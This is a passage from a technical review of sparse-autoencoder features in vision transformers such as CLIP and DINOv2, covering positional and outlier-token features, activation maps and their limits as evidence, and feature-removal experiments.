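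DINOv2 shows a similar change. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to read each token's exact position from the vectors of DINOv2-Base. The classifiers were almost perfect up to layer 8 of 12, and then their accuracy collapsed. Over the same layers, the directions that carry position shrank from a large set to roughly a two-dimensional plane. Early on, the model can give each position its own direction, but a plane has room for only a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. With some noise, those coordinates are still enough to separate left from right, but not one column from the next.

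The dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 has 32,000 features, with an average of eight active per token, and explains more than 88 per cent of the variance. Most of the features activate on only a few images, but three activate weakly across the whole dataset and mark whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the grid. In a patch from the bottom left corner, two of the eight or so active features could therefore encode position.

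Published evidence on position in CLIP's late layers is less direct. For example, Joseph and colleagues found a central bias in L0 at the last layer of B/32. A classifier that predicts position from shuffled images, like the one Mannes and colleagues used, would be a much better test.

### Features specific to one kind of token

Fel and colleagues trained their dictionary on every token of a DINOv2 model with registers, so they could check which features activate on only one kind. Each image supplies 261 tokens: one class token, four registers and 256 patches. For each feature, they averaged the activation at each of the 261 positions over 1.4 million images and called the result its footprint. They measured how concentrated a footprint is by its entropy,

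$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{261} p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's average activation at position t. A feature that activates only on the class token has an entropy of 0. One spread evenly over the four registers has 1.39, one spread over a single column of patches has 2.77, and one spread over all 261 tokens has 5.56. A feature for the whole left half of the grid would score 4.85, which is close to the maximum. Entropy therefore finds narrow footprints more reliably than broad ones.

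Only one feature activates exclusively on the class token, and it does so in every image. Fel and colleagues connect it with the class token's own position vector. The feature probably accounts for the constant difference between class tokens and patches.

Hundreds of features activate only on registers, and many of these respond to whole-image properties such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion or artistic style. The class token also contains information about the whole image, but the dictionary features that represent this information evidently activate on other tokens too.

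The imbalance may partly come from training, since there are four registers for every class token, but this would explain a ratio of about four to one, not hundreds to one. Counting only exclusive features also makes the count sensitive to rare activations, because a feature that activates on thousands of class tokens and a single patch is left out. Counting features with, say, 95 per cent of their activation on class tokens would show whether the class token has so few features of its own.

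Ordinary patches can also carry information from elsewhere in the image. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, Fel and colleagues found what they call an "Elsewhere" feature, which activates on most patches except those showing the animal. When they masked random parts of the image, hiding the animal affected the feature most, even though the feature was active on the background. The background patches must contain information that the animal is elsewhere in the image. Outliers are unlikely to explain this, since the model has registers. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) also reports features without a clear location, whose most active patches can fail to explain what they respond to.

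### Outlier tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of outliers. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37 per cent of patch tokens were outliers with a norm above 150, while most of the others were below 100. The outliers formed around layer 15 of 40, usually on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise patches that add little new information and reuse those patches' tokens to store information about the whole image.

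They tested this by training simple linear models on single tokens. For classification, the model had to recognise the whole image from one token.

| Test | Ordinary patch | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet classes, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft models, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
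| Bird species, accuracy (%) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Car models, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The pixel result is stronger than it looks, because outliers have a higher reconstruction error even though they tend to form on plain patches, whose pixels should be easier to reconstruct than those of detailed patches. The position result is less extreme, because an accuracy of 22.8 per cent is still far above chance, so outliers lose some but not all of their position information.

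The gap in ImageNet accuracy between outliers and ordinary patches is surprisingly small, but Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a larger one in DINOv2-Large. Accuracy was 84.5 per cent with an outlier token and 73.3 per cent with a patch from the centre of the image. The centre usually shows the subject, so this is a demanding comparison for the outlier. The class token reached 85.6 per cent, about one point more than the outlier.

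Darcet and colleagues also found that training a model with registers removes the outliers. The benefit was clearest for DINOv2, where a method for locating objects without labels found 55.4 per cent of them on one benchmark, up from 35.3 per cent. For OpenCLIP the figure fell slightly, perhaps because its patches have other faults or because this method works poorly on its vectors.

### Moving the outliers

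Jiang and colleagues found that a few neurons, which they call register neurons, determine where outliers form. In OpenCLIP B/16, outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons have consistently high activations on them. To move an outlier, they copied each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. That patch became the outlier and attracted the class token's attention. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

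OpenCLIP's accuracy depends on the outliers, but they don't have to be on any particular patch. Moving them out of the image to an extra token, which starts as a vector of zeros, left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3 per cent for B/16 and 76.4 per cent for L/14. Switching off the register neurons instead lowered B/16's accuracy by about 20 per cent.

Turning a patch into an outlier seems to stop most of its local information from reaching CLIP's output. Jiang and colleagues experimented on about 1,000 photographs with a misleading word written on them. The word made CLIP misclassify the photograph 50.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 7.5 per cent when they moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, and to 7.6 per cent when they instead covered the writing in the image.

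Jiang and colleagues studied mainly two models and only the role of neurons, so attention and position vectors may also affect where outliers form. Researchers could use their method to train dictionaries on two sets of patch vectors from the same CLIP model, one with the outliers left in the image patches and one with the outliers moved to an extra token. Comparing the two dictionaries would show how many features of an ordinary patch dictionary exist mainly to represent outliers.

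### Crops shifted by one patch

Ro and colleagues used shifted crops to find which features in a patch dictionary depend on more than a patch's content. They enlarged each image to be one patch wider and taller than the model's grid, then cut one crop from the top left and another from the bottom right. For CLIP B/16, each crop has 14 × 14 patches, and the two share a 13 × 13 area with identical pixels. Each shared patch is one row and one column away from its first position in the second crop, so it gets a different position vector. Each crop also has 27 outer patches that the other lacks.

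They first measured how the class token's attention in the last layer changed between the crops. To compare two maps, they scaled each to sum to one and calculated the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other. The work for each move is the share of attention moved times the distance in grid cells. Attention to ordinary patches moved by 2.50 cells on average, and attention to outliers by 5.39. The gap was larger in the other two CLIP models, at 1.33 against 4.41 cells for L/14 and 1.49 against 5.18 for L/14 at 336 pixels.

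Two cells picked at random from a 13 × 13 grid are a little under seven cells apart on average, so a shift of 5.39 is large. Some of it could arise without any outlier moving. If two outliers ten cells apart split the attention 50 to 50 in one crop and 80 to 20 in the other, the shift is 0.3 × 10 = 3 cells. An outlier also disappears from a crop's map if its norm falls just below the threshold of 60. The map of ordinary attention is less sensitive to such changes because that attention is spread over many more patches. But Ro and colleagues' maps of patch norms do show outliers changing position between crops.

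The Contextual Dependency Score applies the same idea to single features. For each feature, Ro and colleagues took the five images that activated it most strongly and made both crops of each. They then compared the feature's two activation maps over the shared patches:

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

Here p is the number of patches along one side of the grid, and the two Ms are the scaled activation maps of feature j for image m. Dividing by (p − 1)√2, the diagonal of the shared area, makes scores comparable across models with different grids. If a feature's activation in B/16 moves five cells in every image, its score is 5/(13√2), or about 0.27.

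The scores form one large peak at low values and smaller peaks at high values, and Ro and colleagues placed a threshold between them. For B/16 the threshold is 0.14, an average shift of 2.6 cells. With only five images per feature, one unusual image can push a feature over the threshold. For example, a feature that stays still in four images and jumps 13 cells in the fifth scores just above it. The score also does not measure activation strength, so a feature whose activation halves on every patch scores 0.

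| CLIP model | Threshold | Low-scoring features | High-scoring features | Share that score high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 0.14 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29 |
| L/14 | 0.20 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15 |
| L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.13 | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32 |

High-scoring features are closely connected with outliers. In B/16, their total activation averages 83.5 on an outlier and 1.7 on an ordinary patch. Low-scoring features average 10.4 on an outlier and 31.5 on an ordinary patch. In Ro and colleagues' examples, low-scoring features activate on a particular object or visual property, while high-scoring ones have diffuse activation maps and often activate on images with no obvious common subject.

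These patch dictionaries also reconstruct outliers easily. In the supplement by Ro and colleagues, the B/16 dictionary explains 97.9 per cent of the variance on outliers with 13 active features, compared with 90.1 per cent on all patches with 30. A few directions with very large activations probably account for most of an outlier's length. The dictionary could still miss finer differences between outliers from different images, because those differences may be only a small part of the variance.

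### Removing the two groups of features

Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting its part of the reconstruction from every patch vector and training linear models on what was left. For ImageNet, they averaged each image's patch vectors and predicted its class. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories. For depth, they predicted the distance to each point and measured the error, so lower is better.

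| CLIP model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| B/16 | High-scoring | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| B/16 | Low-scoring | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| L/14 | High-scoring | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| L/14 | Low-scoring | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| L/14 at 336 pixels | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
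| L/14 at 336 pixels | High-scoring | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| L/14 at 336 pixels | Low-scoring | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-scoring features roughly halves the segmentation score in all three models, while removing the high-scoring ones changes it by less than one point. Ro and colleagues conclude that low-scoring features carry the local detail that segmentation needs.

Part of this difference arises because the two groups supply different shares of the total activation. On an ordinary patch in B/16, the high-scoring features supply only about 5 per cent, so removing them changes most patches very little, while removing the low-scoring features takes away most of what the dictionary describes. A fairer test would also remove, for each group, a random set of features with the same total activation. If removing the random set matched to the low-scoring group damaged segmentation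 less than removing the group itself, the conclusion about local detail would be much stronger.

The depth test also can't measure how much whole-image information the high-scoring features contribute, because Ro and colleagues attached the unmodified class token to every patch. The linear model could still get whole-image information from that token.

The 336-pixel model is an exception in classification. Removing its low-scoring features raises accuracy from 80.69 to 82.89 per cent, although it lowers the segmentation score by more than nine points. Ro and colleagues suggest that whole-image features become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution. Averaging over patches may also contribute, because outliers have long vectors and so count for more in the average. Removing the features of ordinary patches increases the outliers' share further. Since a single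 outlier can already identify an image well, the new average could be easier to classify.

But the score separates outlier features from local features less cleanly in this model than in the other two. Its low-scoring features are more active on outliers than on ordinary patches (89.3 against 50.9), so removing them changes the outliers too. Ro and colleagues think some of these features represent plain background, where outliers often form.

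Removing either group of features raises accuracy for the 336-pixel model. The new vectors are calculated entirely from the old ones, so they cannot contain more information about the image. The gain must come from making the existing information easier for a linear model to use. Accuracy in these tests is therefore a poor measure of how much information a group of features contains.

### Other encoders

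Ro and colleagues repeated the experiments on DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP 2. The table gives their results for the Base-size models, with attention shifts measured in grid cells.

| Model | Attention shift, ordinary patches | Attention shift, outliers | Segmentation, nothing removed | High-scoring removed | Low-scoring removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 6.96 | 25.26 | 26.11 | 15.47 |
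| DeiT-III | 0.38 | 5.97 | 26.48 | 26.26 | 8.38 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3.75 | 7.18 | 35.62 | 35.39 | 16.93 |

The main pattern holds in all three. SigLIP 2 has no class token, so its attention figures must come from another source, perhaps its pooling head. Removing high-scoring features slightly improved classification at every model size. Removing low-scoring features made it worse, though less so in the larger models, so none of these models repeats the exception at 336 pixels.

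The segmentation scores are low for these encoders. Jiang and colleagues report 48.2 for a linear model on DINOv2-Large on the same benchmark, almost twice the 25.26 here, and model size is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ro and colleagues' linear models may have had too little tuning, since they tried only five settings for each. The large drops are probably reliable, but differences of less than a point are not.

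### Position or surroundings?

Ro and colleagues interpret a high score as dependence on the wider image. The second crop changes position vectors as well as surroundings, but a feature that responded only to position would score low. One that activates on a fixed grid cell would move one row and one column relative to the image between crops, a distance of √2 cells. Its score in B/16 would be 1/13, or about 0.08. A feature for a whole row would score about 0.05. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.14, and the same is true for the other two CLIP models.

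The low-scoring group can therefore contain pure position features as well as features for local content. Some of the damage to segmentation may come from losing position information, which helps a linear model predict sky at the top and floor at the bottom. Testing the low-scoring features on shuffled images would separate the two kinds.

A one-patch change in position can't directly move a feature by five cells, so high scores need another explanation. Even a small change seems to be enough to change which patches become outliers. Larger shifts support this. Ro and colleagues moved the crops of the 336-pixel model by up to six patches. At six patches, a pattern fixed to the grid would move 8.5 cells relative to the image, but attention to ordinary patches moved only 1.96. Attention to outliers moved 5.18 cells after a one-patch shift, almost seven after shifts of two to four patches, and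 5.53 after six.

Position vectors could still influence that choice, since several plain background patches may be almost equally suitable. Two experiments would separate the causes. Replacing only the 27 outer patches of a crop would change the surroundings of the shared patches but not their position vectors. Keeping the crop and shifting the position vectors by one row and one column would do the reverse. If outliers moved only in the first experiment, Ro and colleagues' interpretation would be right.

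### Available information and information the model uses

CLIP's output doesn't depend on the last-layer patch tokens that Ro and colleagues edited, so the removal experiments show what a linear model can extract from those tokens, but not what CLIP uses. The results matter more for systems that take these tokens as input, such as a segmentation model built on CLIP.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments give better evidence about CLIP itself, because they change the outliers in the middle of the network and measure the final output. Researchers could apply the same approach to dictionary features by training a patch dictionary one layer earlier, removing the high-scoring features from the patches, and letting CLIP's last layer run as usual. If accuracy fell more than it does when an equally active random set of features is removed, the class token must be reading whole-image information from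 the high-scoring features. For SigLIP 2, the existing last-layer dictionary would be enough, since that model's pooling head reads the final patches directly.

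## How well do patch features show where something is in the image?

An activation map shows where a feature is active, to the nearest patch. It is weaker evidence of which part of the image caused the activation, because attention has already moved information between patches. It is even weaker evidence of what the feature means, because several features can have almost the same map.

### How to make an activation map

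Making a map takes five steps:

1. Run the image through the vision model and keep the patch tokens from the layer that the dictionary covers.
2. Put each patch token through the autoencoder's encoder. For CLIP B/32 and a dictionary of 49,152 features, this gives a table with 49 rows and 49,152 columns, most of it zeros.
3. Choose one feature and take its column, which holds 49 numbers.
4. Lay these numbers on the 7 × 7 grid in the order in which the model cut up the image, from left to right and top to bottom.
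5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture as colour or brightness.

For a grid p patches wide, the map of feature j is

$$M_j(r,c) = f_j\big(v_{(r-1)p+c}\big)$$

where r is the row and c the column. In B/32, patch 17 goes in row 3, column 3.

A class-token feature has only one activation per image, so it has no such map. A researcher could run patch tokens through a class-token dictionary, but patch tokens are probably unlike the class tokens it was trained on, so the resulting map would be hard to trust. Other methods can trace a class-token feature back to the patches that influence it, but the maps they produce show influence rather than activation.

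The patch size limits how precise a map can be. One cell of a B/32 map covers 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose an object of that size sits where four cells meet, so that it fills a quarter of each. The highest possible intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score that Ro and colleagues used for segmentation, is then 25 per cent, reached by highlighting all four cells. On the finer B/16 grid, the worst placement of the same object still allows 50 per cent. A small object can therefore have a low IoU because of the grid alone.

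A cell can cover even more pixels in the original photograph. CLIP's standard preparation shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then cuts out the central square. For a 640 × 480 photograph, each B/32 cell covers about 69 × 69 original pixels, and the map leaves out a strip 80 pixels wide on both the left and the right.

Enlarging the grid adds no information. *SPG* (Nanaumi, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2026), a study of defect detection, interpolates between cells to get a smooth map. If one B/32 cell has an activation of 4 and its neighbour has 0, the interpolated values fall steadily over the 32 pixels between their centres. An outline drawn where the value is 2 lies on the border between the cells, and one drawn where it is 1 lies eight pixels inside the neighbour. The outline's position depends only on the two activations and the chosen threshold, even though its smoothness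 makes it look as if it follows the object.

The colour scale can mislead too, because many maps set the brightest colour to the highest activation in the image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe a DINOv3 feature that seems to be absent from the bird in their pictures but is active there, only less strongly than on the background. The same scaling makes a feature that barely activates look as strong as one that activates strongly, so a map needs a numbered scale.

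### PatchSAE's maps

Lim and colleagues use a feature's activation map as a soft mask, multiplying each image patch by the feature's activation there, so inactive areas go dark and active ones remain visible. PatchSAE covers layer 11 of CLIP B/16, which gives a 14 × 14 map with cells of 16 × 16 pixels.

In one comparison of two pictures of hens in different styles and settings, one feature is active in both, and its mask picks out the hen each time. Other features are active in only one picture, including one for yellow and one for a net. Some features respond to writing as well as to objects. One activates on the word "milk", and another on both the word "Christmas" and Christmas decorations.

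The maps also change with depth. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and looked at a patch from a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11, the three most active features represent the bridge. At layers 5 and 8, the top three respond to its triangular shape. At layer 2, the features are active mainly on the chosen patch and are hard to interpret. Maps from early layers may therefore be more local but less useful for finding objects.

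Lim and colleagues present these masks as examples and don't score them against masks drawn by people. Their example images may also show small objects poorly, because ranking images by mean activation favours textures and backgrounds.

A fair test would choose a feature for each object using one set of images and score its masks on another. It would also compare those scores with the score of a mask that always highlights the centre, which could do well without using the image because the subject of an ImageNet photograph is usually in the middle.

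### Finding defects and body parts

Nanaumi and colleagues look for defects in photographs of manufactured goods and score their maps against masks in which people have marked the defective pixels. The photographs come from two collections, MVTec AD, which has 15 categories, such as leather, screws and transistors, and VisA, which has 12, such as candles and circuit boards. They train on one collection and test on the other, so the system has no training examples from the test categories.

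Their method has two stages. They first train a TopK patch dictionary with 4,096 features and k = 32 on the last layer of DINOv3 or OpenCLIP. They then freeze it and learn two weighted sums of its directions, one for normal patches and one for defective patches. Each patch gets a defect probability by comparing its vector v with the two sums, g_N and g_A:

$$p_{\text{defect}} = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,g_A)/0.07}}{e^{\cos(v,\,g_N)/0.07} + e^{\cos(v,\,g_A)/0.07}}$$

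If a patch's cosine similarity is 0.35 with the defect vector and 0.28 with the normal one, its probability of being a defect is 73 per cent. Placing these probabilities on the patch grid and enlarging it produces the map that is scored.

The table compares it with two earlier methods that match patches with text prompts. Pixel AUROC is the chance that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random normal one. AUPRO measures how much of each defect the map covers, weighting small and large defects equally.

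| Method | MVTec AD, AUROC (%) | MVTec AD, AUPRO (%) | VisA, AUROC (%) | VisA, AUPRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG with DINOv3 | 92.3 | 87.7 | 96.0 | 89.1 |
| SPG with OpenCLIP L/14 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 94.7 | 87.1 |
| VCP-CLIP | 92.0 | 87.3 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| WinCLIP | 85.1 | 64.6 | 79.6 | 56.8 |

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a neat outline. If 1 per cent of the pixels are defective, and a map highlights 90 per cent of them along with 10 per cent of the normal pixels, only one highlighted pixel in twelve is defective. This can happen with an AUROC of about 96 per cent. For zippers, the OpenCLIP version has an AUROC of 95.2 per cent but an AUPRO of only 55.6 per cent.

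The OpenCLIP version may do worse partly because CLIP, unlike DINOv3, has no training loss on its final patch tokens. Results also vary with the kind of defect. With DINOv3, the AUROC is 99.7 per cent for leather but 65.9 per cent for transistors. Some transistor defects are misplaced components, which can look normal when the model compares each patch with a fixed pair of vectors.

These scores show that patch tokens contain good information about where defects are, but they don't measure the map of a single feature. The two sums together use 211 features when training on VisA and 644 when training on MVTec AD, and human masks determine their weights. The scoring step compares the original patch vector with the sums, so it doesn't use the autoencoder's encoder. Training the same system with two unrestricted vectors in place of the sums would show how much the dictionary contributes.

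Nanaumi and colleagues also make ordinary activation maps for the features with the largest weights. Some of these features activate on cracks and missing parts in several kinds of product, while others activate on parts of one product. They show these maps as examples and score only the combined map.

Biologists can use activation maps to locate body parts. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU dictionary on DINOv2 patch tokens from insect photographs. Two of its features activate on wings and antennae. For each species, they kept features that make up a larger share of the activations in that species than in its genus. They drew boxes around the patches where these features were most active and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, to describe what was in the boxes. This produced a dataset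 of 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

Three experts rated 30 descriptions from each version of the method on a five-point scale. The average rating rose from 3.15 without boxes to 3.91 with them when the prompt had three images, and from 3.00 to 3.84 when it had one. If individual ratings vary by about one point, a gap of 0.76 is roughly three times the expected sampling error, so the improvement is probably real.

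The ratings don't show that the boxes were in the right places. In the published examples, the model describes the whole animal without boxes and briefly describes one part with them. A box around any body part might produce the same improvement. Randomly placed boxes on the insect would be a good control, and boxes drawn by the experts would show how far the automatic ones are from the best possible.

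Pahuja and colleagues also used the descriptions to fine-tune BioCLIP, a model for recognising species. Its accuracy on a separate set of insect photographs rose from 34.8 to 39.9 per cent. Fine-tuning with species labels alone gave 39.6 per cent, so the descriptions added only 0.3 percentage points.

### Why the evidence may lie in other patches

The main objection to activation maps is that attention mixes information between patches, so a feature can activate at one patch because of something at another. The map then shows where the information ended up, which may not be where it came from.

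Suppose a feature activates on the patch showing an animal's mouth, with activation

$$f = \max(0,\; \text{mouth} + \text{eyes} + \text{nose} - 2)$$

where each part counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it isn't. With the whole face visible, the activation is 1, and the map highlights only the mouth. Covering the eyes reduces the activation to 0, although the map gave no hint that they mattered.

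*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a similar CLIP feature. Judging by its most active patches, the feature appears to detect an open mouth, but it also needs eyes and a nose, so Han, Kim and Kwak call it a "roaring face" feature. They found it with Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which uses an attribution method to estimate how much each patch of the input image contributed to a single activation of a feature. One simple attribution method multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the activation changes with that pixel. The patches with large contributions form the activation's effective receptive field.

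Across CLIP features, these fields often differ from the activation maps. Han and colleagues checked them with patch insertion, in which researchers start from an empty or blurred image, put back the patches in ranked order, and record how quickly the activation returns. Ranking patches by their estimated contribution restored or suppressed activations more effectively than ranking them by activation.

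This result undermines the map as evidence of what caused an activation, but the map still correctly shows which patch tokens the feature is active on. The result is expected, because the contribution ranking is designed to find patches that influence the activation, and the insertion test measures that influence. The size of the advantage and the distance between the active patch and the evidence matter more than which ranking wins. For the roaring face, the missing evidence is nearby on the same face, so a reader who looks where the map highlights the mouth still finds the right animal. For the "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, the evidence is the animal but the map highlights the background, so the reader looks at the wrong part of the image.

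A feature with a low Contextual Dependency Score can still depend on other patches. For example, a roaring-face feature would probably score low because the eyes, nose and mouth shift together when the crop moves.

Gradient-based attribution measures how an activation responds to small changes in the image, so it may not predict the effect of a large change such as removing an eye. Covering half the patches produces an image unlike anything in the model's training data, and the activation may change for that reason alone. Comparing several ways of covering patches, such as blurring them and replacing them with patches from other photographs, would show whether the conclusion depends on the method.

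Sharma designed a simpler test for the aircraft dictionary, which covers a convolutional network's 7 × 7 grid. For each of eight features, Sharma took the 50 patches where the feature was most active and blurred the active patch, the 3 × 3 block around it, a random patch and a random block. The random areas control for the effect of blurring itself. The 3 × 3 block covers up to 18 per cent of the image, so the test shows only roughly where the evidence is, and Sharma lists coarse localisation among the limitations.

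Blurring a feature's active area tests whether the feature depends on that area, but not whether the area alone is enough to activate it. For example, blurring the mouth would switch off the roaring-face feature and seem to confirm that it detects mouths. Blurring everything except the mouth would show that the mouth alone doesn't activate it. Running both tests takes little compute and requires no attribution method.

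### When several features share a map

Even if the map locates the evidence exactly, the same patches can contain several properties. A white tail has a colour, a shape and a pose, and a separate feature may represent each. Gu and colleagues show two features that activate on nearly the same regions of the same images, one representing whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

They tried to tell such features apart by changing them and looking at the result. They trained patch dictionaries with 16,384 features on the second-to-last layer of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, both of Large size. To change a feature, they move each patch vector along the feature's direction:

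$$v' = v + (\gamma - 1)\, f_j(v)\, n_j$$

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 4 makes its activation four times as large. The rest of the vector, including whatever the dictionary does not capture, stays the same. The edit changes only the patches that together hold at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The changed tokens go through the model's last layer, and a separate decoder network turns the result into a picture. For a feature that activates on pale tails, the tail grew whiter in the pictures while the bird's pose stayed the same.

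Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures help using pairs of photographs that are similar overall, but where the feature is much more active in one than in the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, received some evidence about the feature and predicted which photograph activated it more. Each test covered 1,000 features with five pairs each, and guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv3 on two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet.

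| Evidence about the feature | NABirds (%) | CUB (%) | Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| High-activation examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High-activation examples and changed pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High- and low-activation examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| High- and low-activation examples and changed pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

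High-activation examples with their maps identify the right photograph in only about two-thirds of the bird and car pairs. The maps help narrow down what a feature represents but leave a lot of ambiguity. The test also favours maps in one respect, because Gu and colleagues left out features with more than 20 per cent of their activation on the background.

Low-activation examples help much more than changed pictures. On NABirds, adding them to the high-activation examples raises the score by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 for changed pictures. This makes sense, because a reader who sees only white tails might think the feature responds to tails in general, until they also see brown tails that leave it inactive. Low-activation examples also take almost no extra work to find, since no decoder is needed.

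On ImageNet, changed pictures lowered DINOv3's accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent. With 5,000 pairs in each test, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. DINOv3's ImageNet dictionary may be less well trained, because its 100 million training tokens amount to less than a third of one pass over the images. But SigLIP 2's ImageNet dictionary was trained on the same number of tokens, and the changed pictures raised its accuracy slightly, from 71.8 to 72.3 per cent. They raised SigLIP 2's accuracy on all four collections, by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

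Part of the small gain from changed pictures may come from the maps. Gu and colleagues write that they supply a map with every high-activation example, but their instructions to GPT-5.6-Terra mention maps only in the test that includes changed pictures, not in the one with only high- and low-activation examples. If the latter test had no maps, the rise from 73.0 to 74.8 per cent on NABirds combines the effects of maps and changed pictures. It would also mean that ordinary high- and low-activation photographs without maps worked better than high-activation photographs alone with maps.

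The way a map is drawn also affects accuracy. In a smaller test with 200 NABirds features, colouring the active regions gave 70.6 per cent accuracy and outlining them gave 67.0 per cent. This 3.6-point difference is larger than the gain from changed pictures in the main test.

The changed pictures are imperfect evidence. When Gu and colleagues put them back through the model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. Some changes evidently get lost or turn into something else between the patch tokens and the picture.

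Location scores can't show what a feature means either. Gu and colleagues also tested a common method that checks whether a text description of a feature leads an object detector to where the feature is active. "Pale tail" and "spread tail" both lead a detector to the tail, so they get the same IoU even if only one is right. The IoU stayed between 0.23 and 0.25 whatever evidence the description came from, but in a comparable test with photograph pairs, the accuracy of such descriptions rose from 62.9 to 67.3 per cent when low-activation examples were available.

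Stevens and colleagues argue in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* that people should be able to understand an explanation and test it in controlled experiments. One of Sharma's aircraft features could be tested this way. It activates mainly on rear landing gear and sometimes on the area around the engines, and its top examples are all Boeing 737s. The map supports the claim that the feature is active around the landing gear. Blurring everything except the landing gear would test whether the gear alone is enough to activate it. Testing the feature on photographs of other aircraft with their wheels down, and of 737s with their wheels up, would show whether it represents landing gear, the 737, or only the two together.

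## How are whole-image features related to patch features?

Researchers relate whole-image features to patch features either by pooling patch activations into a score for the whole image or by tracing a class-token feature back to the patches that influence it. Both approaches find features that affect the model's output. However, no published study appears to have directly tested whether patch dictionaries and class-token dictionaries learn the same features.

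### From patches to images and classes

For feature j, Lim and colleagues score image i by counting the tokens on which the feature's activation exceeds their threshold τ of 0.2:

$$a_i(j) = \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\big[f_j(v_{i,t}) > \tau\big]$$

Adding up a feature's scores for all images in a class gives its class-level score, and doing the same for all images in a dataset gives its dataset-level score. If a feather feature is active on 60 patches in each of 1,300 hen photographs, its score for the class "hen" is 78,000.

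With a different pooling rule, a different image can rank highest. Here are three invented images for CLIP B/16, which has 196 patches:

| Image | Active patches | Activation on each | Maximum | Mean over all patches | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, clear object | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Medium-sized object | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Faint texture | 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 60 |

The small object ranks first by maximum, the medium-sized object by mean, and the texture by count. The count depends heavily on the threshold. If the texture's activation were 0.19 instead of 0.3, its count would drop from 60 to 0, while its mean would fall only to 0.06.

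Lim and colleagues choose example images by the mean, so the images people use to interpret a feature may not be the ones that gave it a high class score.

Counting active tokens also favours patch features over class-token features. A feature that is active on the class token of every hen photograph, but on no patches, scores 1 per image, while a feature active on five patches scores 5, even though CLIP's output comes from the class token.

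### Removing the main features of a class

Lim and colleagues then tested whether features with high class scores matter for classification. They had CLIP classify ImageNet photographs after replacing the output of layer 11 of 12 with PatchSAE's reconstruction, leaving out some of the features. The last layer ran as usual.

Accuracy was 68.25 per cent with the original vectors, 64.82 per cent with the full reconstruction, and 0.1 per cent, or chance level, with every feature removed. Removing the top features of each class lowered accuracy sharply. When only those features were kept, accuracy rose with the number kept. Removing random features, or the top features of the whole dataset, had little effect until many were removed.

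The fall from 68.25 to 64.82 per cent also shows that these runs didn't keep the error term ε(v).

The experiment doesn't show that the features act through the patches, because PatchSAE reconstructs the class token too. By the end of layer 11, the class token already holds a lot of information about the image, so removing a hen feature from that token alone could cause all the damage. Removing features only from the patches would isolate the patches' contribution through the last layer.

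Lim and colleagues appear to use the top features of each test image's true class, which may also help the model choose the correct class. If a photograph shows a hen in front of a tractor, keeping only the hen features removes the tractor and makes "hen" easier to choose. Repeating the test with the top features of a wrong class would measure how much this helps.

### The same patch features with different outputs

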